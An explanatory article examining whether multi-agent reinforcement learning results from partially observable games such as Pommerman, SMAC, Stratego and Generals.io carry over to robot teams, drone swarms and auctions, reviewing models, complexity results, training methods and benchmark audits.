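# Robot exploration, drone swarms and auctions as real-world counterparts of partially observable competitive games

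## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers develop much of it on games, because games run quickly on a computer, produce a clear score and hurt nobody when an agent plays badly, but many hope to use the results elsewhere. Like players in many games, robots exploring a building together, drones in a swarm and bidders in an auction each see only part of the situation, decide for themselves and can tell the others little or nothing.

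Pommerman is a partially observable competitive game modelled on Bomberman. Four agents move around an 11 × 11 board and try to blow each other up. In the team version, two play against two, and each sees only the cells within five of its own position. Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* that strategies developed in the game give insight into real problems with three features. The first is partial observability, meaning that each agent receives only some of the information that determines what happens next. The second is decentralised execution, meaning that when the system runs, each agent chooses its actions from its own observations, with no central controller. The third is sparse and delayed rewards. Pommerman is an extreme case of this, since a game can last 800 steps and the score comes at the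 end.

They gave robot exploration and auctions as examples and cited one paper for each. The exploration paper, by Matignon and colleagues (2012), is about robot teams with poor communication, and the auction paper, by Nanduri and Das (2007), is about electricity markets. They mention drone swarms in a different sentence, without a citation, as a setting where communication is restricted, meaning that agents can exchange few messages, only at some times or places, or none at all.

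The paper gives no other support for the claim. All its experiments set Pommerman agents against other Pommerman agents, and its conclusion is about cutting training effort in the game. The two cited papers show that real problems with some of these features exist, but they cannot show that anyone solved such a problem with something learned on Pommerman. Both are older than the game, which its developers presented in 2018.

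"Insight" could mean either thing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, makes a similar distinction for mathematical models. Two models may be the same object under two names, a theorem may turn one into the other while preserving the value of every strategy, or the two may only look alike. Of the last case, Garrido-Merchán writes, "Resemblance of form is never sufficient."

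### A model that fits all of them

The general model for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, build it from these parts (the letter Z replaces theirs for the last one):

- I is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of states. A state describes the whole situation at one moment. In Pommerman it includes every agent, wall and bomb, and the time each bomb has left.
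- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from each agent makes a joint action, a.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Rᵢ(s, a, s′) is the reward, a number, that agent i receives for that step.
- μ gives the probability of each starting state.
- Oᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive.
- Zᵢ(a, s′, oᵢ) is the probability that agent i receives observation oᵢ after joint action a has led to state s′.

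At each step, every agent i receives an observation and picks an action using its policy πᵢ, which assigns probabilities to actions given hᵢ, everything the agent has observed so far. The actions take effect together, the state changes according to T, and each agent receives its reward. The usual aim is a high expected return. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1.

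The model represents partial observability through Oᵢ and Zᵢ. If all agents could observe the full state and each other's last actions, it would be an ordinary stochastic game. With only one agent, it would be a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The model is general enough to cover card games, driving, warehouses and much else. Pommerman and an electricity auction both fit it, but this is almost no evidence of transfer, because two problems can be written with the same symbols and have nothing in common in T, Rᵢ or Zᵢ.

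*MUTE* (2026), a paper on communication between agents, uses a test task called Hallway. Agents walk down separate corridors, each with its position hidden from the others, and score only if they all reach the end at the same moment. Suppose two robots each start either two or four cells from the end, with equal probability. If both walk straight ahead, they arrive together only when their distances match, which is half the time. If each could see the other, the nearer one would wait and they would always succeed. They can also always succeed without seeing each other if both follow the rule "arrive at step four, whatever your distance".

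But both robots must have the same rule. A second pair, trained separately, might have settled on step five and also always succeeded. If one robot from each pair were placed in the corridors, they would fail every time. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with agents that must send matching symbols, and recommends pairing agents from different training runs to check whether a high training score reflects a convention that only those partners share.

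The game model needs no extension to include messages. Albrecht and colleagues treat a message as part of an agent's action that does not change the state but appears in the other agents' observations. Zᵢ can then represent a broken radio or limited range by setting the probability that a message arrives, which may be zero. Learning agents start without knowing what any message means.

Garrido-Merchán works through a case in which two rescuers who cannot communicate look for a victim behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both enter the correct door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6.0. With a penalty of −2, the rescuers do best by following their own signals, for an average of 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.32 × 2 = 5.36, which is only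 slightly below the planner's. With a penalty of −20, the same behaviour averages −0.4, and they do better to ignore their signals and always go to the same door, for an average of 0. A game and a robot team can therefore have the same hidden information and still call for opposite behaviour, because the penalty for failing to coordinate differs.

### Shared rewards, opposed rewards and why exact answers are out of reach

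The rescuers have identical rewards, so their problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), a partially observable stochastic game in which Rᵢ is the same function R for every agent. Their task is to find the joint policy that is best for all of them, but no joint policy is best for both sides when rewards are opposed. For two players whose rewards sum to zero, *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) defines a solution as the policy with the highest payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent. In Pommerman's team version, partners share a reward and the teams oppose each other. A team faces a Dec-POMDP only if its opponents' policies never change, since fixed opponents are in effect part of the environment.

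Even the cooperative case is very hard. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given expected reward is NEXP-complete for two or more agents when there are fewer steps than states. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer that guessed a solution correctly could write it down and check it in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

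No algorithm can solve every case of the general problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. This has been proved, whereas for NP-complete problems it is only strongly believed. If the classes EXP and NEXP differ, as complexity theorists expect, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two possible actions and receive one of two observations between steps. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the pair has 128² = 16,384. Over five steps, the pair has 2⁶², more than four billion billion. A single agent with partial information can avoid some of this growth by summarizing its history as a belief, a probability for each state of the world. With two agents, such a belief is not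 enough, because each must also predict what the other will do, which depends on a history it has not seen.

The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so the problem may still be easy for a particular pair of robots in a particular building. It explains why practitioners settle for good policies that are not guaranteed to be the best. The resemblance is also old. Bernstein and colleagues gave robot soccer and power grid control as examples of their model sixteen years before Pommerman.

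### How agents learn, and what goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, observes what follows and shifts its policy towards actions that brought high returns. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Sparse rewards make learning slow because most attempts produce no signal.

Meisheri and colleagues first trained a network to copy a scripted player, then improved it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. PPO trains a policy, called the actor, and a critic that estimates how much return to expect from a situation. PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. It also limits how much one update can change the policy, because one large step in the wrong direction can ruin what the agent has learned.

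A competitive game needs opponents, and in self-play the agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The method goes back at least to TD-Gammon, a 1994 program that reached champion level at backgammon. A policy trained this way can become good only at beating versions of itself. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, naive self-play can cycle from rock to paper to scissors without ever settling. Self-play is also of little use to a robot team mapping an empty building, because the team has no opponent.

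Two further problems arise when several agents learn at once. The first is non-stationarity, which means that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a chess player whose weak opening wins until the opponent finds the reply. If the player's algorithm goes on learning from stored games, it will keep recommending the opening after it has stopped working. The second is credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent or action earned a reward. Suppose three robots try to pick up an item and each receives one point, although only two of them did the lifting. The third robot's useless effort is rewarded as much as the others' work, and so are the moves that led to it.

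A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. The algorithm uses every agent's information during training, but each agent then acts only on its own observations. The shared information often goes into a centralised critic, which estimates value from all agents' observations and is discarded after training.

Meisheri and colleagues wrote that restricted communication rules out centralised critics. This is wrong as a general statement. In the textbook account, the critic has no part in choosing actions during play, so a ban on messages during play does not affect it. A developer who trains all the agents on one computer can let the critic see everything. The objection would hold if agents had to keep learning while out of contact, or if they belonged to rivals who do not pool their data, as in financial markets.

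Robots and drones also face the simulation-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs on physical machines. *World Models* (2026), a survey, divides it into a visual gap (lighting, textures, sensors) and a dynamics gap (friction, contact, motor delays). Engineers can make the simulator more realistic or train a policy that tolerates the gap, a distinction *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also draws. Domain randomisation trains a tolerant policy by varying the simulator's properties during training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures and lighting located real objects to about 1.5 cm, and that Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor in 2017 on a policy trained in randomised simulations. Running such a policy on hardware with no further training is called zero-shot transfer.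 Domain randomisation only varies the parameters of one physics engine, so if the engine treats soft objects as rigid, no parameter values will correct the error.

All of this concerns moving a task from simulation to reality, whereas going from Pommerman to a search robot also changes the task. The network of Meisheri and colleagues takes in a stack of 11 × 11 grids and outputs one of six moves. It has no input for laser scanner data, so the trained agent cannot be transferred to the robot. The training method might transfer, but testing this would require training robots with and without it and comparing the results.

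### Five questions for every case

1. Is information hidden? It matters what is hidden, from whom, and whether it would change a decision. In the corridor, the partner's position stopped mattering once both robots had agreed on an arrival time.

2. Does each agent act alone? Garrido-Merchán advises putting such questions to the system as it runs, not to the simulator. His example is a warehouse where a central scheduler sees everything and directs every robot. However many robots it has, that is a problem for one decision-maker.

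3. Is communication restricted, and by what? In Pommerman the rules do it: the 2018 competition allowed no messages, and the 2019 version allowed two bits per step. Elsewhere it may be a wall, a weak radio or the wish to keep a secret from a competitor. Time can be enough. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, in an earlier conference version of the complexity paper, mention two robots pushing a box, for whom every moment spent communicating may be a moment not spent pushing.

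4. Do interests conflict? If they do not, a team can look for its best joint policy. If they do, a score is a fact about a policy and the opponents it met, and it can fall when the opponents change.

5. Did anything learned on a game carry over? A yes requires a policy, a network or a training method that came from a game, ran on the other system and did better there than an alternative. A sentence in an introduction about how similar the two problems are is not evidence of this kind, and neither is a citation.

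## Pommerman, the game behind the claim

*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) describes the game as "less apt for robotics" than RoboCup Soccer, a competition that has run since 1997 in which teams of eleven agents play soccer. The reason given is that Pommerman leaves out sensor input. An agent receives the board as 121 numbers, one per square, so it never has to work out from a camera image where a wall is. If it moves left into a free square, it moves exactly one square. The developers wanted a benchmark for research on cooperation, competition and communication that did not need much computing power.

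### The rules

Each game starts on a random, symmetric 11 × 11 board with an agent in each corner and teammates in opposite corners. Some walls are permanent and others are wooden. The wooden walls separate the agents at the start, so an agent has to blow some up to reach another agent.

The four agents act simultaneously. At each step an agent stays put, moves one square or drops a bomb. A bomb explodes ten steps later and sends flames along its row and column, which kill agents, destroy wooden walls and set off other bombs. Half the wooden walls hide a power-up, which gives an extra bomb, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs. A team wins when both opponents are dead. If both teams still have a living member after 800 steps, the game is a tie.

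Bombs are the only weapon in Pommerman, but an agent that is still learning usually loses when it drops them, because it blows itself up. Resnick and colleagues warned that agents can get stuck never dropping bombs, which keeps them alive but stops them from winning.

The game has three main variants. In the free-for-all, four agents play separately and see the whole board. In Team mode, two agents play against two others with limited sight and no messages. The machine learning conference NeurIPS used this mode for its 2018 competition. Its 2019 competition used Team Radio, which adds a radio channel between teammates.

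Published descriptions disagree about how far an agent can see. The most credible figure is four squares in every direction, a 9 × 9 window. *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) and *Know your Enemy* (Weil, Czech and colleagues, 2023) both give this figure, and both teams built agents for the game. With this window, an agent in the middle of the board sees 81 of the 121 squares, and one in a corner sees 25. Resnick and colleagues write of a 5 × 5 area, which would mean only two squares in every direction. Meisheri and colleagues give five squares in every direction, which can hardly be right, since an agent in the middle would then see the whole board.

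The environment's own paper specifies a radio message of two words from a dictionary of eight. Each word carries three bits, so a message carries six, although Meisheri and colleagues put it at two bits per step. The teammate receives the message one step later.

### How the 2019 agent learned

Meisheri and colleagues wanted a competent Team-mode agent without the enormous amount of training others had needed. They started from SimpleAgent, a scripted player that comes with the game. It finds a route to an opponent and drops a bomb nearby.

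Four copies of SimpleAgent played 50,000 games against each other, and the researchers recorded what each copy observed and did. They then trained a neural network to predict the action from the observation. The network's input was 19 grids, each the size of the board. For example, one grid marked the wooden walls and another marked the bombs. The researchers also added a grid that ranked every visible square by desirability, from power-ups at the top to flames at the bottom.

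Another 100,000 games of PPO followed, in four stages:

1. For 10,000 games against SimpleAgent, they froze the policy and trained only the critic. An untrained critic gives bad advice, and PPO could have followed it and wiped out what the policy had just learned.
2. For 10,000 games, the opponents stood still. The agent learned to walk up to them and bomb them.
3. For 20,000 games, the opponents were SimpleAgents that could not drop bombs. Games lasted longer, and the agent learned to chase and trap.
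4. For 60,000 games, the opponents were ordinary SimpleAgents.

The order mattered, since the agent forgot how to blast walls and collect power-ups when the researchers trained it directly against a fully working opponent. They also trained a comparison agent using PPO without their additions. It learned never to drop a bomb and stayed in its own quarter of the board. It won few games, mostly when an opponent blew itself up or the agent's teammate killed the opponents.

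They also changed the reward to 1 if both opponents died, 0.5 if one did and −1 if neither did. The 0.5 gave the agent something to learn from in games it did not win. The reward did not depend on who killed the opponents, so the agent also received it when they blew themselves up.

Finally, two hand-written rules could override the network's choice of action. The network had copied SimpleAgent's habit of stepping back and forth between two squares when no enemy was in sight. If this went on for some time, a rule called jitter correction used SimpleAgent's script to choose the next two or three moves. The other rule, the action filter, substituted a random move for any action that would put the agent into flames or within range of a bomb about to explode. During training the researchers switched on jitter correction in only 10% of games and the filter in 30%, because PPO becomes unstable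 when the agent's behaviour differs too much from its policy.

### Most of the wins came from the rules

Meisheri and colleagues tested the imitation network and the PPO network with neither rule, with each one and with both. These are the results against a team of SimpleAgents, in percent of about 1,000 games:

| Network | Hand-written rules | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | none | 33.1 | 41.8 | 25.1 |
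| Imitation only | jitter correction | 36.1 | 49.8 | 14.1 |
| Imitation only | action filter | 60.3 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| Imitation only | both | 75.6 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Imitation, then PPO | none | 34.7 | 37.9 | 27.3 |
| Imitation, then PPO | jitter correction | 42.6 | 45.0 | 12.3 |
| Imitation, then PPO | action filter | 62.2 | 7.9 | 29.8 |
| Imitation, then PPO | both | 77.8 | 8.8 | 13.5 |

Together, the two rules raised the imitation network's win rate by 42.5 percentage points and the PPO network's by 43.1. Training with PPO for 100,000 games raised the win rate by 1.6 points without the rules and 2.2 points with them. With 1,000 games per test, chance alone produces differences of about two points, so either PPO gain could be luck.

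With both rules on, PPO cut losses from 12.6% to 8.8%, and against opponents that never move it raised wins from 82.4% to 90.4%. These differences are probably too large to be luck, but they are small compared with the effect of the action filter, which by itself cut the PPO network's losses from 37.9% to 7.9%. Most of those losses must have come from walking into flames that the agent could have seen coming.

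Jitter correction by itself raised both wins and losses, since an agent that stops jittering meets more enemies. It also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because whenever the correction took effect, SimpleAgent, which was also the opponent, chose the agent's moves.

A useful control would have been a player that moves at random under the same two rules. Gao and colleagues had already built a similar random player with an action filter and described it as a competitive opponent for learning agents. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the 77.8% was due to the neural network.

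The hand-written rules are the least portable part of the method, which matters for the claim about real-world problems. The action filter works because the program knows exactly when each visible bomb will explode and which squares the flames will reach. These results could support the general advice to add a hand-written safety check to a learned policy, but that advice doesn't imply that the learned strategies carry over, and a safety check for a drone would have to be written from scratch.

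### The missing teammate

At the start of each training game, Meisheri and colleagues made the teammate kill itself by dropping a bomb and standing next to it.

They left only one agent on the team to solve credit assignment, the problem of dividing credit for a shared reward between teammates. Suppose one agent kills an opponent and then blows itself up, and its partner finishes off the other opponent. Both receive the reward for winning, so the first agent learns that blowing itself up is rewarded.

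During PPO training, the 2019 agent's opponents followed fixed scripts and its partner was dead, which reduced the game to a POMDP, a problem for a single agent. Partial observability and delayed reward, two of the features that are supposed to link Pommerman to robot teams, were still present. But the agent had nobody to coordinate with, so PPO taught it nothing about cooperation. The agents then played the tests in teams of two, although neither had practised with a living partner during PPO.

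A centralised critic might have dealt with the credit problem while keeping the teammate alive. Meisheri and colleagues mistakenly ruled this out because Pommerman restricts communication. The following year, Sun, Xiong and colleagues at Tencent trained a centralised critic on the same Team mode without communication (*TLeague*, 2020). One network chooses each agent's action from that agent's own observations and a memory of earlier steps. A second network, used only for training, receives the internal summaries of both teammates and estimates how well the team is doing, and PPO uses that estimate as its critic. Both agents stay alive and share the team's reward.

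Sun and colleagues' agents learned from scratch to outperform both SimpleAgent and Navocado, the best learning agent of the 2018 competition. They report no run without the centralised critic, so their result does not show that the critic helped. It does show that agents can learn to beat these opponents despite the game's ban on messages.

Gao and colleagues, who suggested centralised training for Pommerman in 2019, noted that the environment does not report whose bomb killed whom, so developers must modify the environment to get that information. A critic that only combines the teammates' observations does not need it.

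TLeague is a general framework for large-scale training, and it chose opponents by a more elaborate method than a scripted curriculum. In 35% of games the agents played against their current selves. In the other 65% they played against past versions under prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks past opponents more often when they are hard to beat. Playing past versions keeps the agent from forgetting how to beat old strategies. The chosen opponent also stays fixed while the agent trains against it, which removes the non-stationarity of a changing opponent. Sun and colleagues closed by asking whether their framework could also handle drone racing, robot swarms and trading, and researchers later used it to train robot cars.

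### Learning and searching

The programs that did well in the 2018 competition either learned in advance or searched through possible moves during the game. The ones that searched were much stronger.

Skynet, the entry of Gao and colleagues, took second place among the learning agents. It used PPO, an action filter and a curriculum of opponents, much as the 2019 agent would, but without imitation. Gao and colleagues had noticed that an opponent standing diagonally next to SimpleAgent can block its escape, so that SimpleAgent's own bomb kills it. Networks trained against SimpleAgent learn this trick and little else. They therefore wrote CautiousAgent, which is identical to SimpleAgent except that it drops a bomb only when the bomb is certain to kill. Skynet won about 70% of games against SimpleAgent and about 10% against CautiousAgent, with most of the other games ending in draws or in Skynet's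 own death.

A 77.8% win rate against SimpleAgent is therefore hard to interpret. The 2019 agent did better against Skynet than one might expect, winning 45.1% of games, losing 12.6% and tying 42.3%, but most of its training and testing was against SimpleAgent and close variants.

Navocado, the winner of the learning category, relied on dozens of days of training against opponents that kept changing. According to *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018), it had trouble cooperating with a teammate it couldn't see because its developers had not treated the game as partially observable.

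Search is hard in Pommerman because four agents with six actions each have up to 1,296 possible joint actions per step. An agent has to look ten steps ahead to see its bomb explode, which makes about 10³¹ possible sequences, and the competition allowed 100 milliseconds per move. The second-place team, eisenach, wrote its search in C++, a fast language, and still looked only two steps ahead on average.

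*Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (Osogami and Takahashi, 2019) describes how the first- and third-place teams dealt with this. Their programs search only the first step in full, then play out a single imagined future, at least ten steps long, in which every other agent simultaneously occupies all the squares it could reach. This is impossible but quick to compute, and an action that leaves room to survive even then is usually safe. Each program counts how many places each agent could survive in and prefers actions that keep this number high for itself and its teammate and low for its opponents.

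The level of pessimism is the number of steps for which the other agents spread out like this. When Osogami and Takahashi raised it from zero to three, the third-place program's win rate against SimpleAgent rose from 92.6% to 99.7%. Its win rate against a copy of itself with no pessimism rose from 36.9% to 77.8%.

The competition had few matches, so researchers ran another 22,500 between the top five teams. The three search programs won 87.1% of their 6,000 games against the two learning programs, Navocado and Skynet, and lost 2.7%. The hardware may have put the learning programs at a disadvantage, but hardly enough to explain so large a gap.

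Osogami and Takahashi explain that search suits the game because the program knows the rules exactly and can work out much of what it cannot see from what it saw earlier. The time limit and the number of joint actions apparently made the game hard for the winners, not partial observability, which is the first feature on the list that is supposed to connect Pommerman to robots. Osogami and Takahashi also suggest that the idea might extend to robots and drones, where a program could treat the objects around it as growing larger over time. This is an unusually concrete proposal for applying work on Pommerman elsewhere, but they did not test it.

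Learning agents have improved since. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, trained theirs against three scripted opponents in turn and then in a population of eight agents that played one another. They dealt with sparse rewards by mixing a reward for exploring, e, with the reward for the game's result, R:

r = αe + (1 − α)R, where α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

Here x is the average number of opponents the agent kills per game. An agent that kills nobody has α = 1 and learns only from exploring. At one kill per game α falls to about 0.17, and at two it is close to zero. If harder opponents reduce the agent's kills, α rises again and the agent goes back to exploring. With a fixed schedule that lowered α over time, the agent got stuck at the second scripted opponent.

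The finished agent won 98.85% of its games against SimpleAgent, 96.23% against Skynet and 88.33% against Navocado. Against the search programs that placed third, second and first in the first team competition, in 2018, it won 30%, 8.89% and 5.17%. Six years after that competition, a learned agent without a search of its own still lost badly to the winner.

In *CATArena* (2025), researchers asked AI coding agents to write Pommerman strategies. Almost all the programs failed, wandering about, standing still or blowing themselves up. Coding agents have changed a lot since October 2025, so this is weak evidence of what current ones could write.

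### Competitive games with hidden information now

Learned agents now beat the best human players in hidden-information games much larger than Pommerman, with less hand-written help than the 2019 agent had. Pommerman is therefore a poor guide to what learning can do in such games.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game. Two players expand across a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, gather armies and try to capture the opponent's base, called the general. Each player sees only its own squares and those next to them. A public scoreboard shows each player's total land and troops, and a good player can use it to infer what the opponent is doing. Straka and colleagues explicitly model the game as a partially observable stochastic game.

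The agent learned with PPO, and its reward depended only on wins and losses. It did not imitate human games, and it played only against its current self, not past versions. Sparse rewards caused the usual problem, because a beginner moving at random almost never captures a general 17 or more steps away. The two generals were therefore placed two to six steps apart at first, then moved farther apart in five stages as the agent improved.

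Two additions that took little compute helped. One was to play with an average of the network's parameters over roughly the last 1,000 rounds of training instead of the latest parameters. After the early rounds, the average was stronger by 65 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. The other was to train only on the quarter of moves whose outcomes differed most from the critic's estimates, which doubled the number of training rounds per day.

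Straka and colleagues trained the agent for seven days on four graphics processors, then let it play on the game's public ranking for two months. It came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18.

The network may also track what it cannot see. One of its attention heads, a component that weighs different parts of the input, tended to focus on the place where the enemy general was hidden. After first contact with the enemy but before the general came into view, it focused on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. This does not prove that the network uses the information to choose its moves.

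The agent has only learned the one-against-one version of the game. Straka and colleagues left the two-against-two mode, which would be closer to Pommerman, for later work, so the result does not show that the method can teach teammates to cooperate.

Stratego hides more information, because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had spent years on the game without reaching the level of the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that reached that level and combines learning with search.

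Ataraxos first learns by playing against itself, making large changes to its policy early on and small ones later. A second network, the belief network, then learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, using the true pieces recorded during self-play as the correct answers. Like a centralised critic, it uses hidden information during training but not during play.

During a game, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate many plausible guesses about the hidden pieces. For each possible move, it plays the game out from these guesses up to 40 moves ahead, averages the results and shifts its policy slightly towards the moves that did best. This takes a little over a second. On the program's own Elo scale, the network scores 2,095 without search and 2,218 with it. Search scores 2,148 if the guesses assume that the opponent moves at random. Without a constraint keeping the search close to the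 original policy, the score falls to 1,733 because the search exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share. Skynet's trouble with CautiousAgent was similar.

Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and had three weeks to look for a weakness. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepMind's program.

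Sokota and colleagues applied the same techniques to games with partners. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, two copies of Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of 25. All the players came from the same training, so the scores do not show how well Ataraxos would do with a partner that had learned other conventions. In dou dizhu, a Chinese card game, two players who cannot talk to each other team up against a third. Like Pommerman's Team mode, it has a partner, an opponent, hidden information and no messages. Ataraxos also beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu.

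These results support the people who hope to learn from games, because they show that large amounts of hidden information no longer prevent strong play, even in teams. But Sokota and colleagues expect practical uses in problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed", which is a demanding condition. Ataraxos played 163 million games in training, over a thousand times as many as the 2019 Pommerman agent, and every one followed the exact rules of Stratego. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in their simulator, and it matched the real game on every square at every turn. A simulator for robots in a building would also have to model the floors, the laser scanners and the radio accurately.

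## Whether game benchmarks require memory and coordination

Stratego, Generals.io and Pommerman all hide some information from the players, but players do not always need it. If agents can win a game without it, their success is weak evidence of how they would perform in a building or a market where hidden information matters.

*Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (Phan, Ritz and colleagues, 2023) describes Dec-Tiger, a small problem in which two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one of them at random. At each step, an agent either opens a door or listens. Listening loses a point and gives the agent a private report of the tiger's location, which is correct 85% of the time. If both agents open the safe door, they score 20, and if both open the tiger's door, they lose 50. If they open different doors, they lose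 100. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, they score 9 for the safe door and lose 101 for the tiger's. The game ends as soon as either agent opens a door.

In a three-step game, agents that ignore what they hear can do no better than listen three times, which loses 6 points. They earn about 5.2 points on average if each listens twice, then opens the other door if its two reports put the tiger in the same place and listens again if they don't. This rule requires each agent to remember its first report, and it works only if the partner follows it too.

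Now suppose the tiger is always behind the right-hand door. The agents still cannot see it, so the game is formally partially observable. But they will soon learn by trial and error to open the left-hand door immediately and score 20 every time, without listening, remembering or thinking about each other.

An easy version like this can also make a bad training method look good. Some forms of centralised training estimate the value of an action from the true state, which the agents cannot see. Phan and colleagues consider a case where the tiger is on the right, but one agent has heard it on the left and the other on the right. Given the true state, opening the left-hand door together is worth 20, but given only what the agents have heard, opening either door together is worth −15 on average and listening again is worth −2. An algorithm that relies on the true-state estimate will teach the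 agents to open a door when they should listen. If the tiger never moves, this flaw does no harm and goes unnoticed.

### StarCraft battles won without looking

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark built from battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate learning agent controls each unit of one army, and a script controls the other army. Agents can see to a distance of nine and shoot to a distance of six, and they cannot send messages. They win by killing every enemy before time runs out. Samvelyan and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars and autonomous drones as problems of this kind, as others did for Pommerman.

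They also compared agents with and without a recurrent network, which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next. Memory made no difference in a battle between two identical armies of eight, but it was crucial when three long-range fighters had to lead five close-combat enemies around the map while shooting at them.

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, went further and trained policies without observations. If a game always starts in the same way and every action has a fixed result, some optimal joint policy depends only on which agent is acting and what step it is. Such a policy is called open-loop, and it plays back a fixed list of moves. Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop policies with two standard algorithms, MAPPO (PPO with a centralised critic) and QMIX (which learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these into a value for the team). Both could use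 the full state during training, as usual, but the policies received only the agent's identity and the step number.

On four maps, the open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as agents that could see the game. On two others, where 8 marines fight 9 and 27 fight 30, their win rates were lower but still high. MAPPO learned nothing on a map where two units face 64, but QMIX found a good open-loop policy there. Both algorithms failed on only four maps. Seeing the game helped overall, but on many maps the agents could largely memorise a sequence of moves.

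SMAC's built-in opponent was also very predictable. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a lightweight alternative to SMAC, tested agents that played at random against this opponent at different difficulty levels and found that the rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. It concluded that the enemy units only ever follow one order, which is to advance on a fixed point and attack.

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement, randomizes unit types and starting positions in every game and gives each unit type its own sight and attack range instead of a common one. No open-loop policy learned to play well on any of the new maps.

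Randomness forces agents to look around, but not to depend on each other. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that another needs but can neither see nor work out. This is rare in SMAC, because agents see farther than they can shoot and start close together. The researchers therefore added a harder challenge in which six agents fight five enemies and only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. Each teammate has a probability p of being able to see that enemy when it comes within range. With p = 1, the trained agents came close to solving some of the maps. They did badly with p = 0 and about as badly with p = 0.5.

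Phan and colleagues made MessySMAC, a variant of SMAC with noisy observations and more varied starting positions. Their training method estimates value from the agents' memories instead of the true state. It was competitive with other methods on SMAC but better on MessySMAC and Dec-Tiger, so SMAC rankings can be misleading for noisier tasks. Researchers still use the original SMAC. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a standard testbed and uses it alongside SMACv2.

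### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, asked the same question of several popular benchmarks. Their 37 scenarios came from these suites:

- MPE (Multi-Particle Environments), simple tasks in which particles move around a plane
- SMAX, a faster reimplementation of SMAC, with maps in the style of both SMAC (V1) and SMACv2 (V2)
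- MaBrax, in which several agents each control part of one simulated robot's body
- Hanabi, the cooperative card game
- Overcooked, a cooking game, in an original version where agents see everything (V1) and a later one that hides information (V2)

They trained agents with MAPPO and with IPPO, in which each agent has its own critic. For both algorithms they compared recurrent networks with memoryless ones, using ten random seeds and tuning the settings for each scenario. They then paired runs that had the same seed, scenario and algorithm, and calculated

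Δ = J(recurrent) − J(memoryless)

where J is the average return in evaluation games. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed whether memory reliably helped. This test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and then checks whether the ranks of the pairs in which memory won add up to more than chance would explain. Tessera and colleagues counted a result as significant if p < 0.05.

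A higher score does not show that agents used their memory, so they also measured history-action relevance (HAR):

HAR = I(M; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, M)

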